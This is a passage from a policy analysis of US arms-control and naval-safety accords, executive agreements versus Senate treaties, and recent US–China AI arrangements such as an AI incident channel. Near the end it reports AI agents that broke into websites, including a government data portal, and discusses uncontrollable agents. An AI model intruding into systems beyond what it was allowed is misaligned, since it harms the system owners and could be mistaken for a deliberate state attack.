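The 1988 agreement may not have covered every missile test that Russia had to announce under New START. In March 2023 Ryabkov would not say whether it did, according to ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War-era deal* (2023). New START had also required notices about deployments, which the older agreement did not cover. But the most immediately important promise, to warn before launching a strategic missile, survived the suspension.

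Russia's suspension of New START is weak evidence that executive agreements are more durable than treaties, because there is no obvious reason why the Senate's vote would have made Russia more likely to suspend the treaty. Putin was objecting to New START's inspections during a war, and he would have had the same complaint if Obama had concluded the same text as an executive agreement.

Putting launch notices in a separate agreement probably did matter, because Russia could suspend New START as a political gesture without affecting them. If the only duty to give notice had been in New START, Russia would have had to make a special exception for it or risk having a test mistaken for an attack. Two treaties could have provided the same protection, although two Senate votes would have been harder to obtain.

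New START's expiry did not end the 1988 agreement. On the day the treaty expired, the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko urged the two governments to keep exchanging launch notices (TASS, *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*). His remarks do not establish that they have. Russia's 2023 promises are better documented than its conduct since February 2026.

### An executive agreement that China switches on and off

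The United States also has an executive agreement on naval safety with China, but its record gives much less support for using executive agreements. The two governments signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It commits the two militaries to regular meetings about safety at sea and in the air, but contains no detailed rules for ships.

The meetings continued after an early crisis. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance aircraft near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot was lost, and China held the American crew for eleven days. Pedrozo, who had advised on the agreement's negotiation, reports that officials discussed this and another recent incident at a special meeting in Guam that September and again in Beijing in December.

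China later showed displeasure by missing or cancelling meetings, but the agreement stayed in force throughout. In December 2020 the American command in the Pacific complained that Chinese officers had not joined a scheduled online session. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, China cancelled the consultations along with other military talks. They resumed in 2024, after Biden secured Xi's consent at a meeting in California.

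The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft between 2021 and 2023, more than in the previous decade, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*. The figure does not show that China's cancellation of the talks in August 2022 made flying more dangerous, because the count begins well before then and Chinese leaders may have ordered both the intercepts and the cancellation for the same political reasons.

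By November 2026 the meetings were regular again. Officers met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November, and agreed on topics for 2027. The Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese navy, the November meeting was meant to implement the consensus between the two countries' leaders. If so, the meetings may depend on that consensus lasting.

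Pedrozo explains why the Soviet precedent might not work with China. Both Cold War navies operated around the world and wanted the freedom to do so, but China objects to American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast. The Soviet Union mainly wanted encounters at sea to be safe, while China would often prefer that they not happen. If surveillance becomes safer, the United States has less reason to stop it, so successful safety talks could work against China's aims.

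Pedrozo also points out that Chinese law enforcement vessels and civilian boats carried out much of the harassment, and an agreement between navies would not cover them. He was arguing against a new accord with China, and some of his points are now outdated, such as his dismissal of the Chinese navy as no match for the old Soviet fleet. His point about the disagreement over surveillance has held up better, and that disagreement best explains why China treats the meetings as optional.

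### Which explanation fits?

Legal form explains survival poorly once the comparison includes more accords. Two treaties that received Senate consent are still in force: the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which is almost exactly as old as the hotline memorandum, and a 1971 treaty that bans nuclear weapons on the seabed, where neither side much wanted to put them. The SALT I Interim Agreement avoided the treaty process but expired in 1977, after its planned five years.

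Few executive agreements limit weapons, partly because of section 33, so there is little to compare with the treaties. To isolate the effect of legal form, it would help to have cases in which presidents accepted missile ceilings on their own authority and others in which they submitted hotline agreements to the Senate. American law makes the first difficult and presidents have had little reason to do the second, so more data of the same kind would not solve the problem.

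The burden of compliance explains which accords survived better than legal form does. The ABM and INF treaties ended when American leaders wanted weapons that the treaties prohibited. New START's inspections stopped for good when Russia decided that wartime inspections were intolerable, and Open Skies required members to admit foreign military aircraft. The hotline costs little to maintain and takes no option away from either side. But the consultations with China are also undemanding, and China has still suspended them.

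A government can easily cancel an annual review to send a visible signal, and it may suffer no harm for months. In 1980, American officials considered postponing the Incidents at Sea review after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Withholding notice of a missile launch is a poor way to send such a signal because it puts the launching country at immediate risk. The other side could mistake the test for an attack and retaliate.

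Mutual interest therefore probably explains more than the burden of compliance alone. Both governments benefit when a test causes no alarm, whatever they think of each other. They also benefit from safe naval encounters, but less evenly, because one side may be using risky manoeuvres to push the other away. Russia's close passes after 2014 and China's intercepts both look more like deliberate pressure than carelessness. This explanation is hard to test, however, because it is tempting to infer a shared interest from the accord's survival.

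Regular contact between working-level staff also helped. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for wreckage. The United States protested through the procedure in the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and the harassment stopped. An American admiral who took part in the 1984 review told Winkler that the Soviet delegation did everything it could there to restore confidence. Another American delegate thought that the Soviet navy valued the agreement because direct dealings with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services, which gave it a reason of its own to protect the accord.

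In a more recent parallel, the American and Russian coast guards kept cooperating on emergencies in the Bering Strait after Russia invaded Ukraine, although they stopped joint exercises (ArcticToday, *Despite Ukraine war, US and Russia continue emergency cooperation*). The two services share a narrow stretch of dangerous water, and either may need the other's help to rescue a crew.

But staff can meet only if their governments let them. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American leaders kept the naval reviews going but cut back the hospitality, and in 1982 the Defense Secretary forbade the delegation to travel overnight outside Moscow. Winkler describes the talks of those years as cordial anyway. The officers who attend the consultations with China may get on just as well, but Beijing still cancelled the meetings in 2022. Good working relations seem to make an accord more useful while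 leaders tolerate it, and may give a navy or a coast guard a reason to lobby for it, but they do not stop a leader from disrupting it to make a political point.

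## Did the executive form avoid domestic opposition?

Neither the hotline memorandum nor the Incidents at Sea Agreement met much resistance in the United States. Their executive form probably explains little of this, since the Senate has approved many treaties without a fight, and some accords that never went to the Senate provoked opposition for years. Because presidents did not need senators' votes for these two modest accords, they probably avoided some hearings and perhaps a few concessions. The executive form made much more difference to controversial accords, because it changed how many supporters the president needed.

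### What critics said about the two accords

The most prominent attack on the hotline came in July 1964, a year after the two governments signed the memorandum. In its platform, the Republican Party (1964) accused the Democratic administration of having "alienated proven allies by opening a 'hot line' first with a sworn enemy". The party described the hotline as part of a "risky path" like the one that began at Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938.

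The platform's complaint about the hotline was about dealing with Moscow before America's allies, and it did not mention the Senate. Yet the same platform criticised the administration for bypassing Congress on another matter, promoting a national electricity grid "without Congressional authorization". Either the hotline's legal form did not bother the drafters or they did not think it worth mentioning.

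The platform also attacked the Limited Test Ban Treaty, on the grounds that the administration had not taken "minimum safeguards" against its possible consequences. The Senate had consented to the treaty ten months earlier by 80 to 19. Most Republican senators had voted for it, though Barry Goldwater, whom the party nominated for president that week, had voted against it. Senate consent therefore did not stop the party from campaigning against the administration's handling of the treaty.

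There is no sign of organised objection in Congress to the Incidents at Sea Agreement, although senators were watching executive agreements closely at the time. In March 1972, two months before Warner signed it, Senator Clifford Case protested on the Senate floor about executive agreements with Portugal and Bahrain over military bases. Senators feared the bases could draw the United States into defending the host country, a risk that rules for keeping ships apart did not carry.

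Four years later Senator Dick Clark complained that presidents were sending trivial agreements to the Senate and keeping important ones from it. His examples of treaties included international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. His examples of executive agreements included SALT I and base agreements with Spain, Portugal and Bahrain. Clark did not mention the Incidents at Sea Agreement, though it would have contrasted well with the collision regulations. He was looking for significant commitments that had bypassed the Senate, and he may not have considered it one.

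### What it cost to win two-thirds of the Senate

Presidents seeking Senate consent to arms control treaties have often had to make concessions to senators or the military, usually involving weapons the treaties did not restrict.

| Treaty | Result in the Senate | What the president promised or offered |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Consent, 80–19, September 1963 | Vigorous underground testing, and readiness to resume other tests |
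| SALT II | No floor vote | More defence spending and a new missile |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Rejected, 48–51, October 1999 | Spending to maintain warheads without testing them |
| New START | Consent, 71–26, December 2010 | About $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for the Limited Test Ban Treaty depend on four safeguards: an active programme of underground tests, well-maintained weapons laboratories, the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and better detection of foreign tests. Kennedy gave Senate leaders written assurances on these points before the vote. The treaty still ended American tests in the atmosphere, but Kennedy had committed himself to continuing them underground. The Senate approved the treaty by a comfortable margin, so he may have conceded more than he needed to, although the margin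 might have been much narrower if the Chiefs had testified against it.

President Carter signed SALT II in June 1979 and tried to win over sceptical senators by supporting a new land-based missile, the MX, and larger defence budgets. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by only nine votes to six. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate, and the Senate never voted on the treaty. The Congressional Research Service notes that treaties without enough support more often stay in committee or never reach a floor vote than get voted down.

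The Senate did vote on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Democrats had pressed for a vote, but when Republican leaders offered a quick debate, it became clear the treaty would lose. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a delay, but a few determined opponents refused. The treaty received 48 votes, short of a simple majority as well as the required two-thirds. Clinton could not have rescued it by seeking an ordinary act of Congress instead, because the Senate would have had to pass that too.

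The two-thirds rule can defeat an accord that most voting senators support. In June 1978, a tax treaty with Britain failed despite a vote of 49 to 32 in its favour. The Senate reconsidered the treaty and approved it four days later by 82 to 5.

Obama needed Republican votes for New START, and 13 Republican senators eventually voted for it. Jon Kyl, who led the Republican demands for spending on nuclear weapons facilities, voted against the treaty even though Obama had promised spending. That promise may still have persuaded some of Kyl's colleagues. Supporters of modernising the arsenal also gained something that did not depend on the treaty's survival, as modernisation has continued since New START expired.

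Even a small number of opponents can use up the Senate's time. In 1992 Senate leaders feared that opponents of START I would talk until Congress adjourned, so they moved to limit debate, and the Senate agreed by 87 votes to 6. During the debate on the INF Treaty in 1988, the Senate had to dispose of proposed amendments to the treaty before it could consider the resolution of consent. Opponents cannot delay an executive agreement in these ways if it needs no vote.

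### The Jackson amendment

Nixon needed only simple majorities for the SALT I Interim Agreement, but he still had to bargain.

On 15 June 1972 Nixon asked members of five congressional committees to support the Moscow agreements. According to the Nixon Foundation's *RN Briefs Congressional Officials on Arms Reduction* (2011), he told them he was not asking Congress to take his decision "on blind faith". He left detailed questions to Kissinger and other officials.

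The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States, including about 1,600 on land compared with 1,054. Its defenders argued that the United States had more bombers, which the agreement did not cover, and led in fitting several warheads to one missile. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, did not think those advantages would last. He proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to levels of strategic forces lower than the Soviet Union's.

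The Senate adopted Jackson's amendment by 56 votes to 35 and then approved the agreement overwhelmingly. On 25 September the House accepted the Senate's version by 308 to 4, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594*. The amendment did not change the agreement reached in Moscow, but it made equal numbers the standard for the next one, and President Ford and Brezhnev settled on equal overall ceilings at Vladivostok in 1974. SALT II also met Jackson's stated condition of equal ceilings, but he still opposed it.

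The choice between a treaty and an act of Congress probably mattered little to Jackson's leverage. The Senate decides almost all amendments and conditions to a treaty by simple majority, as the Congressional Research Service explains, so Jackson's 56 votes would have been enough there too. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty that summer by 88 votes to 2, with much less controversy. The unequal numbers in the Interim Agreement explain the difference better than its legal form.

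Approval by both houses did not convince everyone that Nixon had used the right form. In 1976 Clark listed SALT I among the agreements that had bypassed the Senate, without mentioning that the Senate had voted for it. He apparently did not accept an act of Congress as a substitute for the two-thirds Senate vote.

### From Bricker to the Case Act

Some opponents objected to executive agreements in general. Their opposition was strongest in the early 1950s, when Senator John Bricker, an Ohio Republican, tried to amend the Constitution to restrict the president's power to make international agreements.

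Many Republicans were angry about the 1945 Yalta conference, where Roosevelt, acting on his own authority, agreed with Stalin and Churchill on arrangements for the postwar world. His critics blamed the result for Soviet domination of eastern Europe. Senators from both parties also worried that nobody could define which agreements had to come to them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the Bricker Amendment* recounts that in 1954 Senator Guy Gillette said he had asked the State Department how a treaty differed from an executive agreement. He said the department answered that it had to send treaties to the Senate and did not have to send executive agreements.

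But the campaign was at least as much about treaties that the Senate might approve. In 1920 the Supreme Court had upheld a federal law protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty, although lower courts had struck down a similar earlier law. Bricker's supporters feared that a president and two-thirds of the Senate could use human rights treaties to override the Constitution and the powers of the states. Many particularly feared that such treaties would end racial segregation.

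Bricker introduced a new version in January 1953 with 63 co-sponsors, including nearly every Republican senator. President Eisenhower, also a Republican, opposed it because he thought it would cripple American diplomacy. On 26 February 1954 the Senate rejected Bricker's text by 50 votes to 42. A milder substitute by Walter George, a Georgia Democrat, then received 60 votes to 31, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed.

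Time's *Compromise?* reported that the administration and Bricker could both accept three of the four parts of George's proposal, including a roll-call vote on every treaty. The remaining dispute was about the fourth, which would have let executive agreements take effect as domestic law only through an act of Congress. Even if the amendment had passed, Kennedy could probably have signed the hotline memorandum nine years later without asking Congress, because it needed no change in domestic law.

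The issue returned during the Vietnam War, whose rising toll made many members regret the wide freedom Congress had allowed presidents in foreign policy after the Second World War. Senator Clifford Case wanted presidents to submit important agreements on bases as treaties, and he argued that the framers had intended every agreement "on a matter of substance" to be a treaty. The Case Act was much weaker and let presidents keep choosing the form, which helps explain why Nixon could accept it in August 1972.

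Senator Sam Ervin proposed a stronger measure, S. 3475, which would have delayed most executive agreements for 60 days while Congress decided whether to disapprove them. If it had been in force that May, the Incidents at Sea Agreement might have had to wait as long as a quickly ratified treaty. In 1974 the Senate passed an Ervin bill on executive agreements, but the House did not take it up.

### The fight over Senate Resolution 486

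Clark tried to use the Senate's control over money instead. In July 1976 he and four other senators, including Walter Mondale, introduced Senate Resolution 486. It stated that any agreement involving "a significant political, military, or economic commitment" to another country was a treaty. If the Senate found that a president had wrongly treated such an agreement as an executive agreement, any senator could raise a point of order against a bill to fund it. The objection would no longer apply if the Senate consented to the agreement as a treaty.

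The Foreign Relations Committee held hearings that month. Clark expected a Democrat to win the presidency in November, and he warned that Democrats in Congress had helped create the problem by deferring to presidents they agreed with. He said the separation of powers required insisting on the proper procedure "for proposals we agree with, not simply for those we dislike".

The State Department had estimated that only 2 or 3 percent of executive agreements rested solely on the president's constitutional powers. Arthur Bestor, a historian who testified for the resolution, argued that sending so few to the Senate would hardly burden anyone, so the executive must be withholding them to avoid debate. His argument would apply directly to accords like the hotline. It may have been true of some base agreements, but it is less convincing for a communications link, where a president may simply see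 no reason to take up the Senate's time.

Monroe Leigh, the State Department's Legal Adviser, opposed the resolution, arguing that it would interfere with the president's role as negotiator and the normal rules for passing legislation, and would weaken the House of Representatives. By the department's count, statutes authorized about 86 percent of executive agreements, and the House had helped pass those statutes. If the Senate could declare such an agreement a treaty, it could demand a procedure in which the House had no vote.

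Clark and Leigh then argued about how much the point of order would do. Leigh said it would let a single senator block funding. Clark replied that a simple majority could overrule the objection, and Leigh asked why, in that case, the Senate needed the resolution at all. Even an objection that a majority can overrule takes time and makes senators vote openly on an awkward question, which was presumably why Clark wanted the point of order and Leigh did not.

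According to the published hearings, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty Powers Resolution* (1976), Leigh conceded that presidents should have used treaties more often in recent years, and he had urged the department to submit the latest Spanish bases agreement as one. But he would not name any past agreement that should have gone to the Senate. He first promised to answer later, then wrote that doing so would serve "no useful purpose". He also recalled that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had consulted Senate leaders about the original Spanish agreement in the 1950s and had come away thinking they preferred the executive form. If Dulles understood them correctly, the Senate had helped create the practice it was now criticizing.

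Clark was still pressing for a Treaty Powers Resolution two years later, by which time Mondale was vice president. The CIA's *Senate Floor Debate on S. 3076* (1978) records a long discussion of it on 28 June 1978, while the Senate was considering a State Department bill. The Senate settled that year for asking presidents to consult the Foreign Relations Committee about the form of agreements, without threatening to cut off funding.

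### How the executive branch answered

The executive relied on a constitutional argument as well as on habit and secrecy. Erickson had set out that argument in his May 1972 testimony to Ervin's subcommittee. The text is in *Executive Agreements (1)*, a folder from the White House counsel's files at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library.

Erickson pointed out that the Constitution forbids the states to make any "treaty" but lets them make an "agreement or compact" with a foreign power if Congress consents. The framers therefore knew of international agreements that were not treaties. Erickson also quoted a commentary that proposed a practical test, under which the president should get the consent of the Senate or an act of Congress before finally approving any agreement that creates duties he cannot fulfil without Congress.

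The Incidents at Sea Agreement passes that test easily, and the hotline less easily because it needed money. Many of the agreements that angered senators were harder to defend in this way. The administration said the 1970 agreement with Spain did not commit the United States to defend that country, while Senator William Fulbright and others thought it might. Erickson concluded that this dispute was more about what the agreement meant than about the president's right to make agreements on bases.

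On Ervin's bill, Erickson argued that Congress cannot pass a statute to take away a president's constitutional authority to make an agreement, and that if he lacks that authority, Congress probably cannot grant it by staying silent for 60 days. He also objected to disapproval by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass but the president cannot veto. Antonin Scalia, later a Supreme Court justice, defended the same position for the Justice Department in May 1975. In a cover note in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Executive Agreements (3)*, he wrote that he had cut some passages from his testimony because the White House budget office had persuaded him they were "true but impolitic".

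The Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha* supported much of the objection to concurrent resolutions. It struck down a similar device, a one-house veto over immigration decisions, but did not settle which agreements a president may make alone.

According to a July 1976 National Security Council memo held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Ford had also met Case and Representative Clement Zablocki a year earlier and persuaded them to delay legislation on executive agreements. By the time of the memo, the issue was "once again alive", with Clark's resolution in the Senate and a House bill that would have let Congress nullify agreements.

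### Opposition that outlasts a president

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran suggests that avoiding the treaty process can leave opponents able to undo an accord later. Under the non-binding deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United States and other governments agreed to lift sanctions. Before the negotiators had finished, 47 Republican senators published a letter to Iran's leaders warning that the next president could revoke an agreement that Congress had not approved.

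Congress intervened in the Iran nuclear deal while Obama was still president. In May 2015 it passed a law, by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House, that gave it time to review any deal before Obama could lift the sanctions it had imposed. In September, 58 senators voted to proceed to a final vote on disapproving the deal, two short of the 60 needed. Most Democrats sided with Obama, and the deal went ahead with the support of 42 senators.

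Obama still faced a fight in Congress over the Iran nuclear deal, but the executive route let him win with only a minority of votes. As a treaty, the deal would have needed 67 votes if every senator had voted. Trump opposed the deal throughout his campaign and withdrew from it in May 2018.

Obama almost certainly could not have made the deal more durable by seeking a treaty, because 58 senators were against him. His realistic choice was between a deal that might not last and no deal. The deal did limit Iran's programme while it was in force, though opinions differ on whether that was worth the concessions.

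The Paris Agreement on climate change followed a similar course, although it is a binding agreement. It legally requires governments to set emissions targets and report on them, but not to meet them. At the end of the negotiations, the United States insisted that a sentence on developed countries' emission cuts use "should" instead of "shall", partly because a binding duty to cut emissions would have strengthened the case for sending the agreement to the Senate. Obama joined in 2016 without asking for the Senate's consent. Trump took the United States out in November 2020, Biden brought it back in February 2021, and Trump took it out again in January 2026.

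The Paris Agreement was negotiated under an older treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The Senate consented to the convention in October 1992 by a division vote, which counts senators without recording their names. The Foreign Relations Committee said at the time that any later agreement adopting targets and timetables should also come to the Senate. Critics of the Paris Agreement thought Obama had ignored that understanding, and his administration replied that the Paris targets were not binding.

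Senate consent did not stop Trump from ordering the government to withdraw from the convention too, in a January 2026 memorandum that also covered dozens of other international bodies. The United States did stay in the convention longer than in Paris. It remained a member for more than 33 years, including Trump's first term, when he left Paris but kept the country in the convention. But the convention also demanded much less than critics thought Paris did, so its longer life is not clear evidence that the Senate's vote protected it.

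### Did opponents object to the form or to the stakes?

The Senate has routinely approved treaties without a fight when little in them seemed objectionable, which is good evidence that the treaty process does not create opposition by itself. On 21 October 1998 it approved 30 treaties in a single division vote, after agreeing to skip its normal procedures. Two years later it approved 33 in a day. In the early 1950s it approved two consular treaties with only two senators in the chamber, and the bad publicity led it to record more of its votes.

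The Senate would probably have consented to the hotline memorandum and the Incidents at Sea Agreement, though a vote would have taken longer. The Limited Test Ban Treaty restricted American weapons programmes, yet only 19 senators voted against it, far fewer than were needed to block it. Two voted against the ABM Treaty. Few senators who accepted those treaties seem likely to have rejected a teleprinter link or rules against buzzing ships. A vote on the hotline might still have caused some difficulty, because critics who wanted an ally to have the first link could have demanded that as a condition of their support.

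Presidents tend to use executive agreements for matters they expect Congress to accept, so the lack of opposition to most of them is weak evidence that the form itself prevents opposition. The base agreements with Spain, Portugal and Bahrain are better evidence. They were executive agreements that involved military commitments, and senators objected to both the commitments and the form. An accord's importance seems to determine whether people oppose it, while the executive form gives those who already have reason to object another grievance.

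Legal form can decide the outcome when an accord has substantial support but less than two-thirds of the Senate. Obama could not have preserved the Iran deal in 2015 under the treaty rules. The test ban treaty that the Senate rejected in 1999 lacked even a simple majority, so lowering the requirement to a majority would not have saved it. A president with overwhelming support gains little from avoiding the Senate, apart from saving time and escaping the conditions it might attach.

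Without a treaty vote, opponents need other methods. Congress's tools for influencing an agreement vary with the type of instrument (Congressional Research Service, 2023). Congress can hold hearings, demand the text or refuse funding. There is no sign that the hotline's critics ever seriously tried to stop its funding.

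## What legal form have United States accords on AI taken so far?

Almost all United States accords on AI are non-binding. The main exception is a Council of Europe convention that the Biden administration signed in 2024, but no president is known to have ratified it. The accords with China are less formal than the hotline memorandum. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an AI incident channel, but they announced it in separate statements and have published no signed text.

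| Accord | Legal form for the United States | What exists on paper | Does it include China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Non-binding instrument | One text that governments endorse | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Non-binding instrument | One text that governments endorsed | Yes |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Signed, so not yet binding | Full text with a ratification clause | No |
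| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Non-binding instrument | Separate accounts by each government | Yes |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Apparently a non-binding instrument | Separate statements by each government | Yes |
| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Apparently a non-binding instrument | An American official's account | Yes, by that account |

### Declarations that governments endorse

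In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It issued a revised text that November after talks with other governments, and more than 50 eventually endorsed it, though China and Russia did not. Endorsing governments say they will have senior officials oversee the most consequential military uses of AI, test the systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The drafters made clear that these commitments are not legally binding.

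The February version also included a promise that the United States, Britain and France had already made in 2022, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The drafters left the promise out of the November version.

The Congressional Research Service lists a "Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy" among the non-binding instruments that the State Department has reported to Congress. The title differs from the declaration's by one word. The department's published reports begin in October 2023, a month before the revised declaration came out, so the understanding is probably the declaration under another name, though it could be a later text that repeats the same commitments. The department reported the text despite its military subject, presumably because its own diplomats had negotiated it and the exemption for Defense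 Department instruments did not apply.

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 took the same form. At a summit in Britain, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable AI systems could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. They promised to cooperate on research into those risks but took on no specific duties.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States told the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, in a 2025 submission that such instruments offer flexibility to record shared understandings or make political commitments with few procedural requirements. The AI declarations fit that description, since dozens of governments could endorse them without asking their legislatures.

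But an administration can reject even a non-binding text. In February 2025 the Trump administration refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. A year later, at a summit in Spain on military AI, the United States and China both declined to join a declaration that about 35 governments endorsed. Neither declaration would have needed the Senate's consent, so the administration must have objected to the content or to making such promises in a large group.

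### A convention signed but not ratified

In September 2024 the United States signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. The United States is an observer there and took part in negotiating the convention.

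Governments that join the convention must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law. They have more freedom in how they deal with private companies. They need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. The convention would therefore do little about the risks that the talks with China are meant to address, even if the United States ratified it.

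The convention enters into force once five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have consented to be bound. An American signature alone does not count as consent. Neither Biden nor Trump appears to have sent the convention to the Senate.

A president might be able to join the convention without the Senate's consent. The convention allows governments to join by "ratification, acceptance or approval", and Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change by acceptance, without going to the Senate. A president who did the same here would need to argue that existing American law was enough to carry out the convention, and senators might well dispute that. The Trump administration is unlikely to try, given its objections to international rules on AI.

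### The Biden–Xi statement of 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed nothing, but each government included this point in its own published account of the meeting, so there is little doubt that the leaders agreed on it.

Their statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information on which a leader would base that decision. A president could keep the final choice and still rely on an AI system for warning of incoming missiles. The statement also gives neither government a way to check what the other is doing.

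The United States gave up very little by agreeing to the statement, because American policy already required human control. Congress adopted a similar principle a month later in its annual defence authorisation act. The act applies to American forces whatever China does, while the statement gives each government some reason to expect the other to maintain human control.

### Two statements about one incident channel

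Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials worked out more of the arrangement in trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry put the dialogue under the two countries' existing trade consultation mechanism, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said the two sides had already held a first session.

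Xi's state visit to Washington followed immediately. Afterwards the White House described the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two documents' wording on AI is so similar that officials almost certainly coordinated it.

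| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The channel | "Agreed to establish" one for "SI incidents" | "Agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |

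The most visible difference between the American and Chinese accounts is the name for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use his term. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respects the phrase used by the American side, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, and the ministry kept writing "AI".

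This is probably only a difference of labels, because Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general and the two governments seem to mean the same thing. Researchers normally use the word for systems far more capable than people, and in that sense a channel for "SI incidents" would have no incidents to handle yet. The two governments would still have to agree on a term before they could sign a common text.

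Neither government has mentioned a signed text on AI. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, wrote that the summit ended "without a formal AI agreement". They wrote this a few hours before the White House released its fact sheet, but the fact sheet's wording on AI does not contradict them.

The Chinese list also hints that the governments had no formal document planned for the AI channel. After the eight numbered items, the ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so it was willing to announce a planned document. It announced no such plan for the AI channel. The two governments might still have exchanged letters privately, or might sign a memorandum later.

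Based on their published statements, the two governments appear to have made a non-binding promise to create the channel. The statements set no deadline for opening it and assign no duties once it is open, so an official could hardly judge whether either government had kept its promise, except by checking whether the channel existed. The hotline memorandum, by contrast, already specified the cable route and the equipment.

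Congress may never formally receive the September commitments either, because the State Department usually does not submit summit outcomes that the government has published within 30 days.

### What counts as an incident, and who answers?

In comments in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked "who sits at each end" of the line and whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash.

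The answer to the second question depends partly on the first. If someone stole an American model, American officials might suspect China and use the channel to protest, so they would want a diplomat or a security official at the other end. In a market crash they would want the finance ministry or the central bank. An intrusion by a runaway AI system is closer to what people usually mean when they compare the channel with the hotline, and it would need someone with enough technical knowledge to explain what the system was doing.

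Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gave an example of this last kind. OpenAI had acknowledged that its autonomous agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If agents did the same to sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, LaRoche wrote, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. He thought a hotline could help.

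A warning about a runaway agent would also depend on people outside government. In 1963 each government controlled the missiles it might need to explain, but an AI incident could begin inside a private company. Officials could then warn Beijing only after the company had noticed the problem and told them.

According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent said future discussions in the dialogue could cover how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In November he added that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. These are subjects for discussion, and he did not present them as a definition of an incident.

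Nobody has announced which agencies will run the channel. The commerce ministry counted it among the results of the trade talks, so the officials who lead the dialogue may end up running it. The channel would then have senior people who already meet often, but it would also be tied to a trade truce that both governments have extended only until 10 January 2027. China has suspended military safety talks before over unrelated disputes.

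### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which he counted among the main achievements of the trip. His words, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports them, contain at least three versions of it:

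- humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are quite different promises. The first would bar a ship's defences from choosing by themselves to shoot down an incoming missile, while the third would allow it because firing an interceptor is not launching a major operation. The third would also allow AI systems to choose every target in an offensive once a commander had approved it.

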